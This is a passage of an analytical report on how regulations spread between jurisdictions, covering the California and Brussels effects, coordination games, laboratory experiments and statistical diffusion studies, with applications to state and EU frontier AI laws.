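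Whether the California effect occurs depends largely on whether a rule governs a product or how it is made. If a country bans leaded paint, no exporter can sell leaded paint there. If it instead orders its own paint factories to clean their waste water, a foreign factory that pollutes its river can still sell there, since its paint is no different. The foreign firm has no reason to clean up or to ask for such a law at home, while firms in the strict country pay a cost that their competitors avoid. Swire concludes that much of environmental law falls outside the California effect, including limits on factory pollution and the protection of wetlands. The distinction matters for frontier AI laws because most of their duties concern how developers work.

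The distinction between product and process rules isn't absolute, because a government can make a production method a condition of import. When Europe restricted fur from animals caught in leg traps, Canada and, to a lesser extent, the United States tightened their policies. A European ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones did not change American policy, which Princen explains by the much higher cost of changing American beef production. Multinational companies may also press for tougher process rules abroad if they already meet them and their competitors don't. Greenhill and colleagues even report a California effect for labour rights, which concern production almost by definition.

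A race to the bottom on process rules isn't inevitable either. Vogel and Kagan cite an argument by Debora Spar and David Yoffie that firms are most likely to weaken rules when their products are uniform, costs differ a lot between countries, and moving is cheap. Few industries meet all these conditions.

Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Competition, cooperation and communication*, model a group of countries whose product rules are getting stricter because members with strict rules can block imports on health grounds. The countries then agree on a minimum standard. Lax members have to raise their rules to meet it, but strict members can no longer block goods that meet it by claiming they are dangerous. Firms in the strict countries now face cheaper imports, so their governments have an incentive to lower their rules to the minimum, which then also acts as a maximum.

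Trading up also leaves some participants more committed to the common rule than others. The large market's government adopted the rule for its own reasons and would probably keep it even if nobody followed. The followers keep it mostly for access to that market. If the large market relaxed its rule, some exporters would want to go back to cheaper products, while others that had already paid for the change might defend the rule at home because it still burdens their rivals. Reform is easier than among equals because the large market's government is the obvious one to move first, but the followers can do little to bring it about.

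### The Brussels effect

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, applied a similar argument to the European Union. The legal scholar Anu Bradford holds that EU rules become global rules through market forces alone, without treaties or threats. In *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the argument, Bradford (2014) sets out five conditions:

- **Market size.** Foreign firms must have too much to lose by leaving. An EU directive on recyclable materials in cars had little effect on American car makers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
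- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs expert staff and the power to fine firms or shut them out.
- **A preference for strict rules.** A firm that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too, but not the other way round.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rule must apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave. When the United States tightened its corporate governance law in 2002, scholars disagreed about whether standards rose worldwide or foreign companies left American stock exchanges.
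- **Non-divisibility.** Firms must find it better to follow one rule everywhere than to run different versions for different markets.

If the first four conditions hold, the EU can control what foreign firms sell in Europe. Its rule reaches customers elsewhere only if the fifth also holds.

Suppose a paint maker sells a million tins a year, 400,000 of them in the EU. Lead-free pigment adds 50 cents to the cost of a tin, and a second production line costs $200,000 a year to run. If the firm makes lead-free paint only for the EU, it pays $400,000 a year, half for pigment and half for the extra line. If it makes all its paint lead-free, it pays $500,000 for pigment. So it will run two lines and keep selling leaded paint outside the EU.

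If the EU took 700,000 of the tins, two versions would cost $550,000 and one version would still cost $500,000, so the firm would sell lead-free paint everywhere. The European tins cost the same under either plan, so the choice depends on whether upgrading the tins sold elsewhere costs less than keeping a second line. Even a very large market can therefore fail to change a firm's conduct elsewhere if separate versions are cheap, and a fairly small one can succeed if they are expensive.

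Other governments' choices also affect the firm's calculation. In the first example, suppose a country that buys 300,000 of the tins copies the EU's limit. That leaves only 300,000 tins that could legally contain lead, and upgrading them costs $150,000, less than the second line costs. The firm switches entirely to lead-free paint, so the remaining countries get it without passing a law.

In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gives several reasons why a firm may not divide its business between markets. The reason may be legal. Companies can't complete a global merger in some countries and not in others, so the strictest competition authority can in effect decide for all of them. It may be technical, as when a company can't easily separate European users' data from other users' data. It may also be economic, or a matter of reputation if a company doesn't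 want to tell customers elsewhere that they get less protection than Europeans.

Some of these obstacles are more durable than others. A merger will remain indivisible, but if engineers find a cheap way to separate a data system's users by location, firms can return to the laxer version outside Europe without any legislature acting.

Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the de facto Brussels effect, firms follow EU rules worldwide while other countries' laws stay the same. In the de jure effect, other countries adopt similar rules into law. This may happen because firms that have already adapted lobby for it, as in Vogel's argument. But governments also copy EU law because the texts are detailed and available in many languages, the EU offers technical help, and a government with few specialists can avoid much of the drafting. Copying for these reasons is closer to learning or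 emulation, so a copied law is poor evidence that market pressure caused the copying.

The two forms also differ in how long the result lasts, because the EU can change the common rule more easily after a de facto effect than after a de jure one. Where only firms' conduct has changed, no foreign law prevents a paint maker from relaxing its recipe everywhere once the EU relaxes its limit, though it must bear the cost of changing its production. If ten countries have written the EU's old limit into their statutes, each has to amend its own, and some may not do so for years.

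Firms may end up following a combined standard that is stricter than any one government's rules. If one jurisdiction has the strictest limit on lead and another has the strictest limit on mercury, a company that sells the same paint in both has to meet both limits. If either government relaxed its limit, the company would still have to meet the other's.

### How many governments must start

Vogel starts with a market that gains from a strict rule even if it acts alone. *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* (Genschel and Plümper, 1997) considers what happens when no country gains by acting alone. It compares common capital requirements for banks, which spread widely, with a European tax on interest, which governments never agreed on. It explains the difference with a type of diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling, which plots what a country gets from joining a common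 rule and from staying out, depending on how many others have joined.

Suppose ten identical countries are considering a strict rule, and let x be the number of other countries that have joined. In the converging case, joining gives a payoff of x − 2 and staying out gives x/2. In the diverging case, joining gives x/2 − 2 and staying out gives x. Joining carries a fixed loss of 2 in both cases, and every country gains when another joins. Members gain more than outsiders from each new member in the converging case, and less in the diverging case.

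| Others that have joined | Converging: join | Converging: stay out | Diverging: join | Diverging: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 9 |

If nobody joins, every country gets 0. A country that joins alone gets −2, so none does. In the converging case, three countries can join together without losing anything, because each has two partners and gets 0. A fourth member would raise each member's payoff to 1. Genschel and Plümper call the size of this smallest viable group k. The three founders would still need a binding agreement, because a founder that left would get 1 instead of 0.

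The fourth country gets 1 by joining and 1.5 by staying out, so a small favour or a mild threat is enough to bring it in. The fifth gets 2 either way. The critical mass is more than four other members. With five, an outsider gets 3 by joining and 2.5 by staying out, so the remaining countries join one after another without persuasion.

The rule was hard to start, but once all ten countries have joined, each gets 7 and would get only 4.5 by leaving alone. Six would have to leave together before the other four preferred to follow.

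In the diverging case, cooperation needs five founders to be viable, each of which has four partners and gets 0. Their cooperation makes staying out more attractive. With five members, an outsider gets 5 by staying out and 0.5 by joining, so the founders would have to offer it more than 4.5 to join. The last outsider would need more than 6.5. No country ever joins unprompted, and each founder could get 4 by leaving. Tax havens work this way, since being one of many brings in little money but being the only one can be very profitable.

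All ten countries would still be better off with the rule, getting 2.5 each instead of 0, so a treaty might bring them all in. It would not last without enforcement, because any member could get 9 by leaving. A map showing all ten countries as adopters would look the same in the diverging and converging cases, though the rule would need constant enforcement in the first and almost none in the second.

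The size of k also affects whether negotiations succeed. A small group can leave out the countries that object. The capital rules, for example, began as a deal between two governments. If the group has to be large, it must include some of the objectors, who can hold out for concessions or block the agreement.

Vogel's case fits into the same diagram. Suppose a country gains 1 by adopting the strict rule alone, perhaps because its own voters value clean air. If the payoff is x + 1 for adopting and x/2 for staying out, every country adopts the rule without any agreement. If the payoff is instead x/2 + 1 for adopting and x for staying out, the first two countries adopt it, the third is indifferent, and the rest stay out. Genschel and Plümper call the first outcome the complete California effect and the second the incomplete California effect.

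Countries sometimes come under pressure to adopt rules they don't want. Vogel and Kagan describe a study of financial rules in which Beth Simmons asks whether other countries gain from copying a leading financial centre and whether the leader suffers if they don't. With money laundering, other countries gain little from strict checks and may profit from lax ones, but their laxity harms the leading centres, which therefore push strict rules through international organizations. The rules spread, but the reluctant countries still have no reason of their own to keep them. With the exchange of information between securities regulators, other countries gained nothing by copying the leader and the leader lost nothing when they didn't, so policies stayed different.

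### Great powers and rival blocs

The ten-country example gives every country equal weight, but the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that the largest markets decide the result. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, he argues that effective global rules exist if and only if the great powers, then the United States and the EU, agree on them. Smaller countries and campaign groups can affect how governments negotiate, but the great powers can always take the matter to a friendlier organization.

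Whether the great powers agree depends on adjustment costs, the costs to a country of changing its existing rules. Growing trade increases the rewards of common rules but does little to reduce these costs. They are highest where domestic groups have invested most in the existing rules and can't easily switch to another activity. Farmers, for example, can't move their land, so they fight to keep the existing rules.

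Suppose two powers have different rules, and each would gain 5 from sharing one. If either must give up 3 to change its rule, a common rule benefits even the power that changes, though each would prefer that the other change. If one must give up 3 and the other 10, the first adopts the second's rule. The common rule is then the one with the more entrenched defenders, which need not be the better one. If both must give up 10, they keep their separate rules.

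*International regulatory interaction*, a conference paper, notes that countries may also differ in how much they value having a common rule. If sharing a rule is worth 5 to one country and 1 to another, and each would lose 3 by changing its rule, the first will adopt the second's rule but the second will never adopt the first's, so the country that cares less about sharing gets its own rule adopted without having to act.

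When both powers refuse to change, smaller countries have to choose between them. Drezner (2005) argues in *Globalization, harmonization, and competition* that increasing returns lead each power to recruit as many allies as it can, so countries converge strongly around more than one rule. Suppose there are eight smaller countries, and each ally of the other power adds 1 to the value of adopting that power's rule. If the allies split evenly, switching brings a power 5 + 4 = 9 and costs 10, so neither switches. If six of the eight join one side, switching brings the power with two allies 5 + 6 = 11, so it switches, provided that its own allies do too.

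Drezner's main example is genetically modified food, where American and European rules differed and the rest of the world divided between them. Such a division can last even though ending it would produce a net gain. With the allies evenly split, the power that switched would lose 1 and the other would gain 9, so the other could in principle pay it to switch. But the payment would have to satisfy the farmers and firms that bear the cost of the change, and they may not trust a promise of compensation.

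In a reply in Cato Unbound, the political scientist Ann Florini objects that this account explains the limits of global rule-making by adjustment costs alone. According to a summary of the debate there, she also argues that globalization changes what states see as their interests. If so, the 5 and the 10 in the numerical example could change during the negotiations, and a stalemate that looks permanent could end without either side gaining allies.

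Bradford disagrees with Drezner about rival blocs. She argues that if the five conditions for the Brussels effect hold, firms follow the stricter rule everywhere, even while the great powers disagree. For example, Drezner expects little coordination on consumer products because established industries defend the existing rules. Bradford expects strict rules to spread most easily for these products because consumers can't move away.

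Drezner and Bradford can both be right about the same product, since Drezner's argument is mainly about governments and Bradford's is mainly about companies. If farmers can cheaply separate modified grain from the rest, they can serve both markets and the two rules can coexist. If they can't, many may grow only what the stricter market accepts, and the laxer government's law remains in force with little effect on what they plant. Researchers can measure the cost of separating the two versions, and that cost is a better guide to which account applies than the number of governments on each side.

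Adjustment costs also help rules persist, because they are switching costs that discourage a great power from changing its rule whether or not others follow it. A smaller country in its bloc stays for a different reason, which is that its rule would otherwise no longer match its largest customer's. Two blocs of the same size and age may therefore have quite different weak points. If the great power's own farmers come to accept a new rule, its bloc may change quickly, but a reform in one of the smaller members would probably not spread.

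## Laboratory experiments on getting stuck and switching

Economists still disagree about whether the typewriter market settled on the worse keyboard, and nobody can rerun that history to find out. In a laboratory, researchers can make one shared option better than another, pay participants according to what their whole group chooses, and observe whether the group reaches the better option. Most participants are students playing for small sums, so the results are better evidence on how people in general handle coordination than on how governments do.

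### Large groups and the worst outcome

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known of these experiments in 1990. Crawford's (1991) *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* describes the design. Fourteen to sixteen students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. The group's lowest choice determined how much everyone's effort produced, as on an assembly line that moves at the pace of its slowest worker. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own.

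| Own effort | Lowest effort in group: 7 | Lowest: 4 | Lowest: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing alone, so all seven levels are stable. Level 7 pays almost twice as much as level 1. The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 percent had moved down to 1. Weber notes in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that in all seven groups at least one person chose 1 in every round after the third.

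Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent of players reached 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend, so the fixed pairs probably succeeded partly because each player could influence what their partner did next.

The payoffs explain much of the effect of group size. A player who moves from 1 to 7 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. Moving makes sense only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, that means being more than 50 percent sure of one person, while in a group of fifteen it means being about 95 percent sure of each of the other fourteen. If each of them is 90 percent likely to choose 7, the chance that they all do is about 23 percent.

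Weber compiled results from several such studies, comparing the lowest choice in each group after five rounds. The lowest choice was 7 in 86 percent of the 37 pairs. Among the 27 groups of three, it was 7 in 18 percent and 1 in 37 percent. It was 3 or lower in all ten groups of six, and 1 in all fourteen groups of eight or more.

Large groups slid to the bottom wherever they began, so this isn't path dependence. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which groups of nine earned more when the group's middle choice was high, and each player lost money by being far from it. With a few minor exceptions, each group settled on its middle choice from the first round, so how well it did depended on how it happened to start. A rule that works only if every government follows it should resemble the first game. History would matter much more for a rule that mainly requires governments to stay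 close to one another, which should resemble the second.

Weber tested whether a large group could avoid falling to 1 by starting small. Five groups that began with twelve members all fell to 1. In nine other sessions, two people began and the rest joined later, usually one at a time, after seeing the lowest choice in every earlier round. Three of these groups still had everyone choosing 7 when they reached twelve members, and three had fallen to 1 by then. In three more sessions, the newcomers did not know the group's history, and all three groups were at 1 by the time they had eight members.

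Harmonized rules often spread similarly, one government at a time, and each newcomer can read the earlier statutes. Weber's results suggest that a demanding common rule has a reasonable chance of surviving such growth, especially if newcomers know that the others have followed it.

### Temporary rewards

To raise effort in groups that had fallen to the lowest level, Van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort for a few rounds. 84 percent of players immediately chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. After the researchers restored the cost, 84 percent of players were choosing 1 again within five rounds.

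*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) reported a very different result with groups of four playing the employees of a firm. Each player chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week, and the firm's output depended on the lowest number chosen. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) gives the payoffs in an experimental currency. A player received 200, minus 5 for each hour of their own effort, plus a bonus for each hour of the group's lowest effort. The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds, and most groups fell to the least efficient outcome.

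With that bonus, a player who moves alone from 0 to 10 hours loses 50, while all four players gain just 10 each if they move together. Moving makes sense only for a player who is at least 94 percent sure of each of the other three. The researchers then raised the bonus, to 14 in some groups and by less in others. At 14, a joint move gains each player 90, and the necessary confidence falls to about 71 percent. (Brandts gives 76 percent, which does not fit the payoffs.)

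Raising the bonus improved coordination, but large rises worked no better than small ones. Almost every player increased their effort after a rise of any size, and many who held back at first followed once others had increased theirs. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the bonus worked mainly as a signal for everyone to increase effort together. Restarting the game alone did not get groups out of the trap. A longer history of failure weakened the effect of the bonus but did not eliminate it.

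When the researchers reduced the bonus again, groups that had reached high effort generally stayed there. The result most likely differs from the 1990 experiment because four people can maintain trust more easily than fifteen. The kind of help may matter too. Choosing 7 carries no risk when effort costs nothing, so it doesn't show that a player would choose 7 when effort costs money. Employees with the higher bonus still risked losing money, so each could see that the others were willing to take that risk.

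If governments behave like these groups, a modest, temporary reward offered to all of them at once could move them to a better rule that they would keep after the reward ended. The US Congress might, for example, pay every state that adopts a new definition by a certain date. Offering the same money to only one state would do little. But the players who kept up their effort after the bonus fell were earning more than they had at the start, so the experiment is not evidence that a temporary reward for adopting a bad rule would have a lasting effect.

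### A better platform that always won

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to reproduce the keyboard story in 2009. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, eighty people in groups of four chose between two trading platforms over 15 rounds, but only one platform, usually the inferior one, was open for the first five. Once the second opened, every group ended up on the better platform. When the better platform also cost more to join, it took four rounds to reach 90 percent of the market.

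Hossain and Morgan found that groups never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty contests, according to a quotation in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. HKUST reports that they concluded this kind of trap is a worry for theorists rather than a real problem in markets.

The design probably explains much of the difference from the minimum-effort game. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reprints the payoffs. Each group had two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. A player did best on a platform with many players of the other type and no one else of their own. In one version, each player earned 9 after fees if everyone used the better platform, 7 if everyone used the inferior one, and 1 if they were alone on either.

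Suppose all four are on the inferior platform, and one buyer and one seller leave for the better one. The two who move still earn 7 each, because each has a trading partner and no competitor. The two left behind drop from 7 to 5 each, and would get 9 if they followed together. So half the group can move without losing anything, and the other half then has a good reason to follow. In the minimum-effort game, a single person who stays behind prevents everyone else from gaining by the move.

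Hossain and Morgan tested a case in which the better (payoff-dominant) platform was also the safer (risk-dominant) choice. If the other three players chose by tossing coins, the better platform would pay about 5.4 on average and the inferior one about 3.9. In a large minimum-effort group, by contrast, the safest choice leads to the worst common outcome. In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, the opening of the second platform also gave everyone an obvious moment to move.

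Bozzo (2009), an economics blogger, objects that this experiment leaves out the mechanism in Arthur's model. The payoffs in the experiment depended only on who was using a platform in the current round, and did not grow with past adoptions. All four players also chose at the same time, so an early lead could not build up and draw in later adopters. Bozzo is right. The experiment shows that people can overcome a head start when everyone chooses afresh each round and switching has no extra cost, but it is weak evidence about standards that people have spent years building on.

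Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with Norwegian students and got the same result. They then raised one payoff from 8 to 19, for a player on the inferior platform who had both trading partners there and no competitor. This does not alter which common choices are stable, because nobody is in that position when the whole group chooses the same platform. But the better platform's share stayed below 30 percent in the last ten rounds, when players could choose freely.

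The groups did not settle on the inferior platform either. In the final set of rounds, 27 percent of players switched platforms from one round to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. Players were also about 10 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform when the inferior one had opened first.

The new payoff resembles what a state gains when it keeps a lax rule after its closest rival has tightened, and so attracts the rival's companies. In the experiment, this kind of temptation stopped groups from agreeing on anything. They failed because cooperation was unstable, not because they were locked in, though an observer who saw only that they had not adopted the better option might confuse the two.

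### Who pays and how many must move

Unlike these experiments, Ballard and Boosey's *Dynamic coordination with switching costs* charged players for switching. The players were in pairs, could not talk, and did not know at first which of their platforms were compatible. If a pair's platforms didn't match, exactly one player had to switch and pay for it, and each preferred that the other do it. If both switched, both paid and their platforms still didn't match.

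When matching platforms guaranteed success, players were less likely to switch at the start if switching cost more, as theory predicts. When matching platforms sometimes failed, players couldn't be sure whether a failure meant a mismatch, and they coordinated later and less often. Two governments with incompatible rules may be in a similar position. Each prefers that the other rewrite its law, and neither can easily tell how much of their firms' trouble comes from the difference.

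In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues studied how many people in a larger group must switch before the rest follow, using online groups of 20 to 30. Players met in pairs and earned money for giving the same name to a pictured face. After a group had agreed on a name, a planted minority began to insist on a different one. Minorities of about 25 percent or more overturned the convention, and smaller ones generally failed. Neither name was better, so the experiment measured the effect of persistence rather than argument.

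In an experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021), players' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, but anyone who departed from it alone was still penalized. A threshold model, which weighs the benefit of change against the penalty for not conforming, correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon a harmful norm. Many groups kept a harmful norm even when they could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups changed once the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits. This comes closer to excess inertia than the platform experiments do, and shows that it can happen when people know what they would gain.

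### From students to governments

The results for pairs and groups of four are the most relevant to frontier AI rules, since only three American states and the EU have adopted them. Groups of this size sometimes fail to coordinate, but they recover fairly easily. Centola's 25 percent threshold should not be applied to these four governments, because whether the others follow one of them depends far more on its size than on its being a quarter of the group. The laboratory players all counted equally, but California's departure from the common text would matter more to developers than a small state's.

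Governments can also talk to each other. Weber notes that communication helps small groups coordinate, although large ones find it difficult even then. Legislatures can also make a law conditional on what others do, an option no player in these experiments had. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, American states have agreed to change how they award their presidential electors, but only once enough states have joined. A state could amend its AI law on similar terms and avoid the risk of moving alone.

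It also matters whether a change can work if one state holds out. If New York requires a new test in safety frameworks, developers can run the test and publish the same document everywhere. New York then gets most of the benefit even if no other state follows, unlike in the minimum-effort game, where one holdout lowers the payoff for everyone who switched. But if New York redefines which models its law covers, and the new definition conflicts with the old one, developers may have to keep two sets of records until the other states change theirs.

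Inertia is more likely in legislation than in the laboratory because legislatures act slowly. Players in the minimum-effort game got ten attempts in an afternoon, and those who held back could see within minutes that others had moved. If a legislature reconsiders a law once a year, ten attempts take a decade. In the meantime, auditors train staff and companies build procedures around the old rule, which makes switching more expensive in a way that most of these experiments leave out. Elections also bring in lawmakers who weren't there when the states last acted together, although unlike Weber's uninformed newcomers, they can look up what happened.

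Perhaps the largest difference is that players receive a table showing which option is better, while governments have to find out and may not want to. Daniel Butler, Craig Volden, Adam Dynes and Boris Shor (2017) tested officials' willingness to learn in two experiments within surveys of US municipal officials. The officials read about other cities' policies on zoning or home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Those whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less interested, but stressing that it had succeeded, or that officials of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this bias. Officials who favoured such policies were also less willing to learn from the opposing party.

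The experiments measured interest in learning more, not whether participants would amend a law, but they are the only ones here with participants who govern. They suggest that evidence about a better AI rule will spread more easily between some governments than others. Party loyalty is unlikely to keep California, New York and Illinois from learning from one another, since Democrats govern all three. It could be a bigger obstacle if the better rule came from a Republican state.

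## Statistical studies of how rules spread

Political scientists and economists collect the dates on which many governments adopted a rule and look for patterns in who followed whom. These data record what governments did, whereas an official who asks to read more about another city's zoning policy may never vote for it. Unlike the students in the laboratory, these governments face real costs and voters. But their neighbours, trading partners and problems are not randomly assigned, so it is hard to tell whether governments influenced one another or merely had the same reasons to act.

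### How the studies work

Many of these studies use an event-history model, which estimates the chance that a government adopts a rule in a given year. Suppose fifty states could pass a law on lead water pipes, and ten do so in the first year. The data for that year have one row for each state, with ten marked 1 and forty marked 0. The next year has forty rows, because the ten adopters drop out. The researcher then estimates how a state's chance of adopting the law varies with its income, its politics and the number of its neighbours that already have the law.

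Other researchers compare governments in pairs. They score how similar two countries' policies are at several dates and test whether the similarity grows faster in pairs that trade heavily or belong to the same organizations. Twenty-four countries make 276 pairs, but a change in one country's law affects 23 of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 276 unrelated cases would. A country that adopts a policy also becomes more similar to every earlier adopter, no matter which of them it copied, if any.

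A spatial lag is a number that summarizes other governments' policies, each weighted by its expected influence. The weights need not involve distance. To test whether exporting to strict markets leads countries to adopt strict rules, a researcher would weight each foreign market by its purchases. If a country sells $2 billion of cars to a market whose exhaust limits are at level 4, and $1 billion to a market at level 1, its lag is 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. If it sold all $3 billion to the laxer market, its lag would be 3. If trading up occurs, countries with a higher lag should have stricter limits at home.

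### Alike without influence

Suppose half of all states have many lead pipes, and each of these states has a 20 percent chance of passing a pipe law in any year, whatever other states do. The other half have few lead pipes and a 2 percent chance. Each state has one neighbour of the same kind. Among states that have not passed the law after one year, those whose neighbour has passed it have about an 18 percent chance of doing so in the second year, compared with about 9 percent for those whose neighbour has not. A researcher who looked only at neighbours would conclude that a neighbour's law doubles a state's chance of passing one, although no state in this example influences another.

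When neighbouring governments adopt the same rule one after another, they may be influencing each other or responding separately to a shared cause. Social scientists call this an identification problem, because the same data fit both explanations and more data of the same kind would not separate them. Braun and Gilardi (2006) write that patterns of successive adoption "can emerge from fully independent decisions". Researchers usually try to solve the problem by adding the shared cause to the model. This works if somebody has measured that cause, for example by counting lead pipes, but researchers rarely have figures for everything that makes neighbouring governments alike.

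Governments that learn only from their own experience can also appear to copy one another. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) model governments that know a policy's ideological position but not how well it works, which they can learn between the first period and the second. Each government learns only from its own experience in one version of the model, while in the other it also learns from other governments' experiments. The two versions produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that ignored each other. For example, ten states might each try a cheap remedy, see it fail, and turn to the same expensive one a few years later.

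The two versions also differ in some ways that researchers can test. *Simulating policy diffusion through learning* (Adam 2016) studies the problem with computer simulations that compare independent learners with governments that rely heavily on others' experience. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, by Butler and colleagues, avoids the problem with survey experiments in which the researchers decided what each city official read.

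Even when one government's rules do influence another's, it is hard to establish how. Under learning, competition and emulation alike, a government is more likely to adopt a rule after its neighbours have. Gilardi (2010) judges that the evidence usually can't distinguish convincingly among the three. To separate them, a researcher has to identify a different set of influential governments for each mechanism.

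### Smoking bans in American cities

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested for learning, competition, imitation and coercion in the spread of three kinds of anti-smoking policy among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. For learning, they looked at how widely other cities in the same state had adopted a policy, since a city can learn more from a policy that many others have tried. For competition, they looked at nearby cities, where smokers might go to eat if their own city banned smoking in restaurants. For imitation, they looked at the nearest larger city. For coercion, they looked at the state government, which could pass its own law or forbid cities to pass stricter ones. The tobacco industry lobbied states to forbid stricter city laws.

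Shipan and Volden found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Larger cities learned better from other cities, worried less about losing business to their neighbours and imitated less.

The coercion result is probably the firmest, because a state that forbids stricter local laws removes most of the reason to pass one. The learning result depends on a rougher measure, which Shipan and Volden describe as the opportunity to learn. If many cities in a state ban smoking, the remaining cities have more to learn from, but their residents may also dislike smoke just as much. The imitation measure has a similar weakness, since officials in a small town may study the results of the nearest big city's ban more closely than anyone else's.

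### Environmental policy in 24 countries

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, studied a much broader set of rules, forty environmental policies ranging from limits on lead in petrol to targets for recycling glass. They asked experts in 24 countries which of these policies their country had in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. All the countries were European except the United States, Mexico and Japan. The table gives the average share of the 24 countries that had each policy.

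| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forty policies | 11% | 26% | 46% | 78% |
| Policies with a binding international rule | 21% | 56% | 74% | 86% |
| Policies without one | 11% | 18% | 33% | 70% |
| Policies that affect trade | 12% | 31% | 52% | 82% |
| Policies that do not | 10% | 16% | 34% | 70% |

The countries also became stricter overall. Even policies that no international law required had reached 70 percent of the countries by 2000, so legal obligation can't be the whole explanation. The second row may also exaggerate the effect of legal obligation, because a policy moves into that row when an international rule on it becomes binding, and governments may find it easier to agree on such a rule once many of them already have the policy.

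To explain the trend, Holzinger and colleagues scored every pair of countries on 89 points of comparison. They checked whether both countries had each policy, whether they used the same kind of instrument, such as a tax or a limit, and how close the numbers in their policies were. The average pair was 4 percent alike in 1970 and 56 percent alike in 2000. Countries agreed more on whether to have a policy (65 percent) than on the numbers in it (33 percent).

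They compared pairs of countries because simpler measures of convergence can mislead. Suppose three countries limit a car's carbon monoxide to 20, 22 and 24 grams per kilometre, and ten years later the limits are 3, 3 and 20. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, rises from 0.07 to 0.92. This suggests sharp divergence, even though two of the countries now have identical limits and only one has lagged. A few outlying countries had a similar effect on the real limits, whose coefficient rose from 0.30 in 1980 to 1.03 in 1990 and fell to 0.27 in 2000.

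Holzinger and colleagues then estimated what made pairs grow more alike over each decade. Their model gives each decade its own average, which absorbs whatever affected all the countries at once, such as the rise of environmentalism in the 1970s. Three things stood out:

- Joint EU membership added about 3 percentage points of similarity per decade.
- Joining other international organizations with binding rules added about 4 points for a pair that was one standard deviation above the average.
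- Long membership of organizations where officials meet and exchange information added about 3.6 points, measured in the same way.

Trade between the two countries had no effect distinguishable from zero, even for policies that affect trade, where the theory of competition predicts the strongest effect.

Communication made countries more likely to have the same policies, but it did not bring their exact limits closer together. Officials who meet regularly seem to adopt the idea of a limit but not a particular number. Limits on heavy metals discharged into rivers were an exception. They converged and became stricter, even though no international law set them and, because they govern how factories operate, competition should have loosened them. Holzinger and colleagues attribute this largely to discussions within the EU, and mention that Hungary copied Germany's standards.

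The null result for competition does not rule out an effect. Holzinger and colleagues suspect that governments foresaw a race to the bottom and agreed on common rules to prevent it. If so, competition caused some of the harmonization, but its effect would appear in the model as an effect of the agreements. They also suggest that countries may compete by enforcing their laws weakly, which data on adopted laws can't show. Finally, trading up concerns sales of a regulated product to a stricter market, but they measured total trade between two countries, regardless of the goods or which country had the stricter rules.

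### Trading up in car exhaust limits

In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) graded the exhaust limits of up to 147 developing countries from 0 to 4, according to the EU's successive standards, Euro 1 to Euro 4. They then calculated a spatial lag for each country from its exports of cars and car parts and the strictness of the limits in the countries that bought them.

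In 2008, a lag one standard deviation higher raised the odds of a country having limits one step stricter by about 90 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance of reaching a given level into a 66 percent chance. Foreign investment in a country's car industry, which brings in companies that can already build cleaner cars, raised the odds by about 45 percent.

However, countries that export cars to Europe probably differ from other countries in many ways, so Perkins and Neumayer also compared each country with itself over time, from 1993 to 2008. This method, called country fixed effects, controls for anything permanent about a country, such as its geography or colonial history. They also controlled for anything that affected all countries in a given year. The export effect remained, but the investment effect did not. They attribute this to the many gaps in the investment data, which may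 be right, but until someone fills those gaps, the evidence for exports is clearly stronger.

The result is consistent with trading up, but it does not show that each step of the theory took place. Exporters may have lobbied for stricter limits, but a government may also have tightened them to prepare its industry for foreign markets, or because exporters had shown that local factories could build cleaner cars.

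Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, used an event-history model to study whether and when 129 countries first adopted exhaust limits strict enough to require catalytic converters. The data run from 1980 to 2000, by which time 46 countries had such limits. In an average year, about 1 percent of the countries that lacked the limits adopted them. Saikawa's estimates imply that a country that sent all its car exports to countries with the limits had about six times the odds of adopting them in a given year as a country that sent none there.

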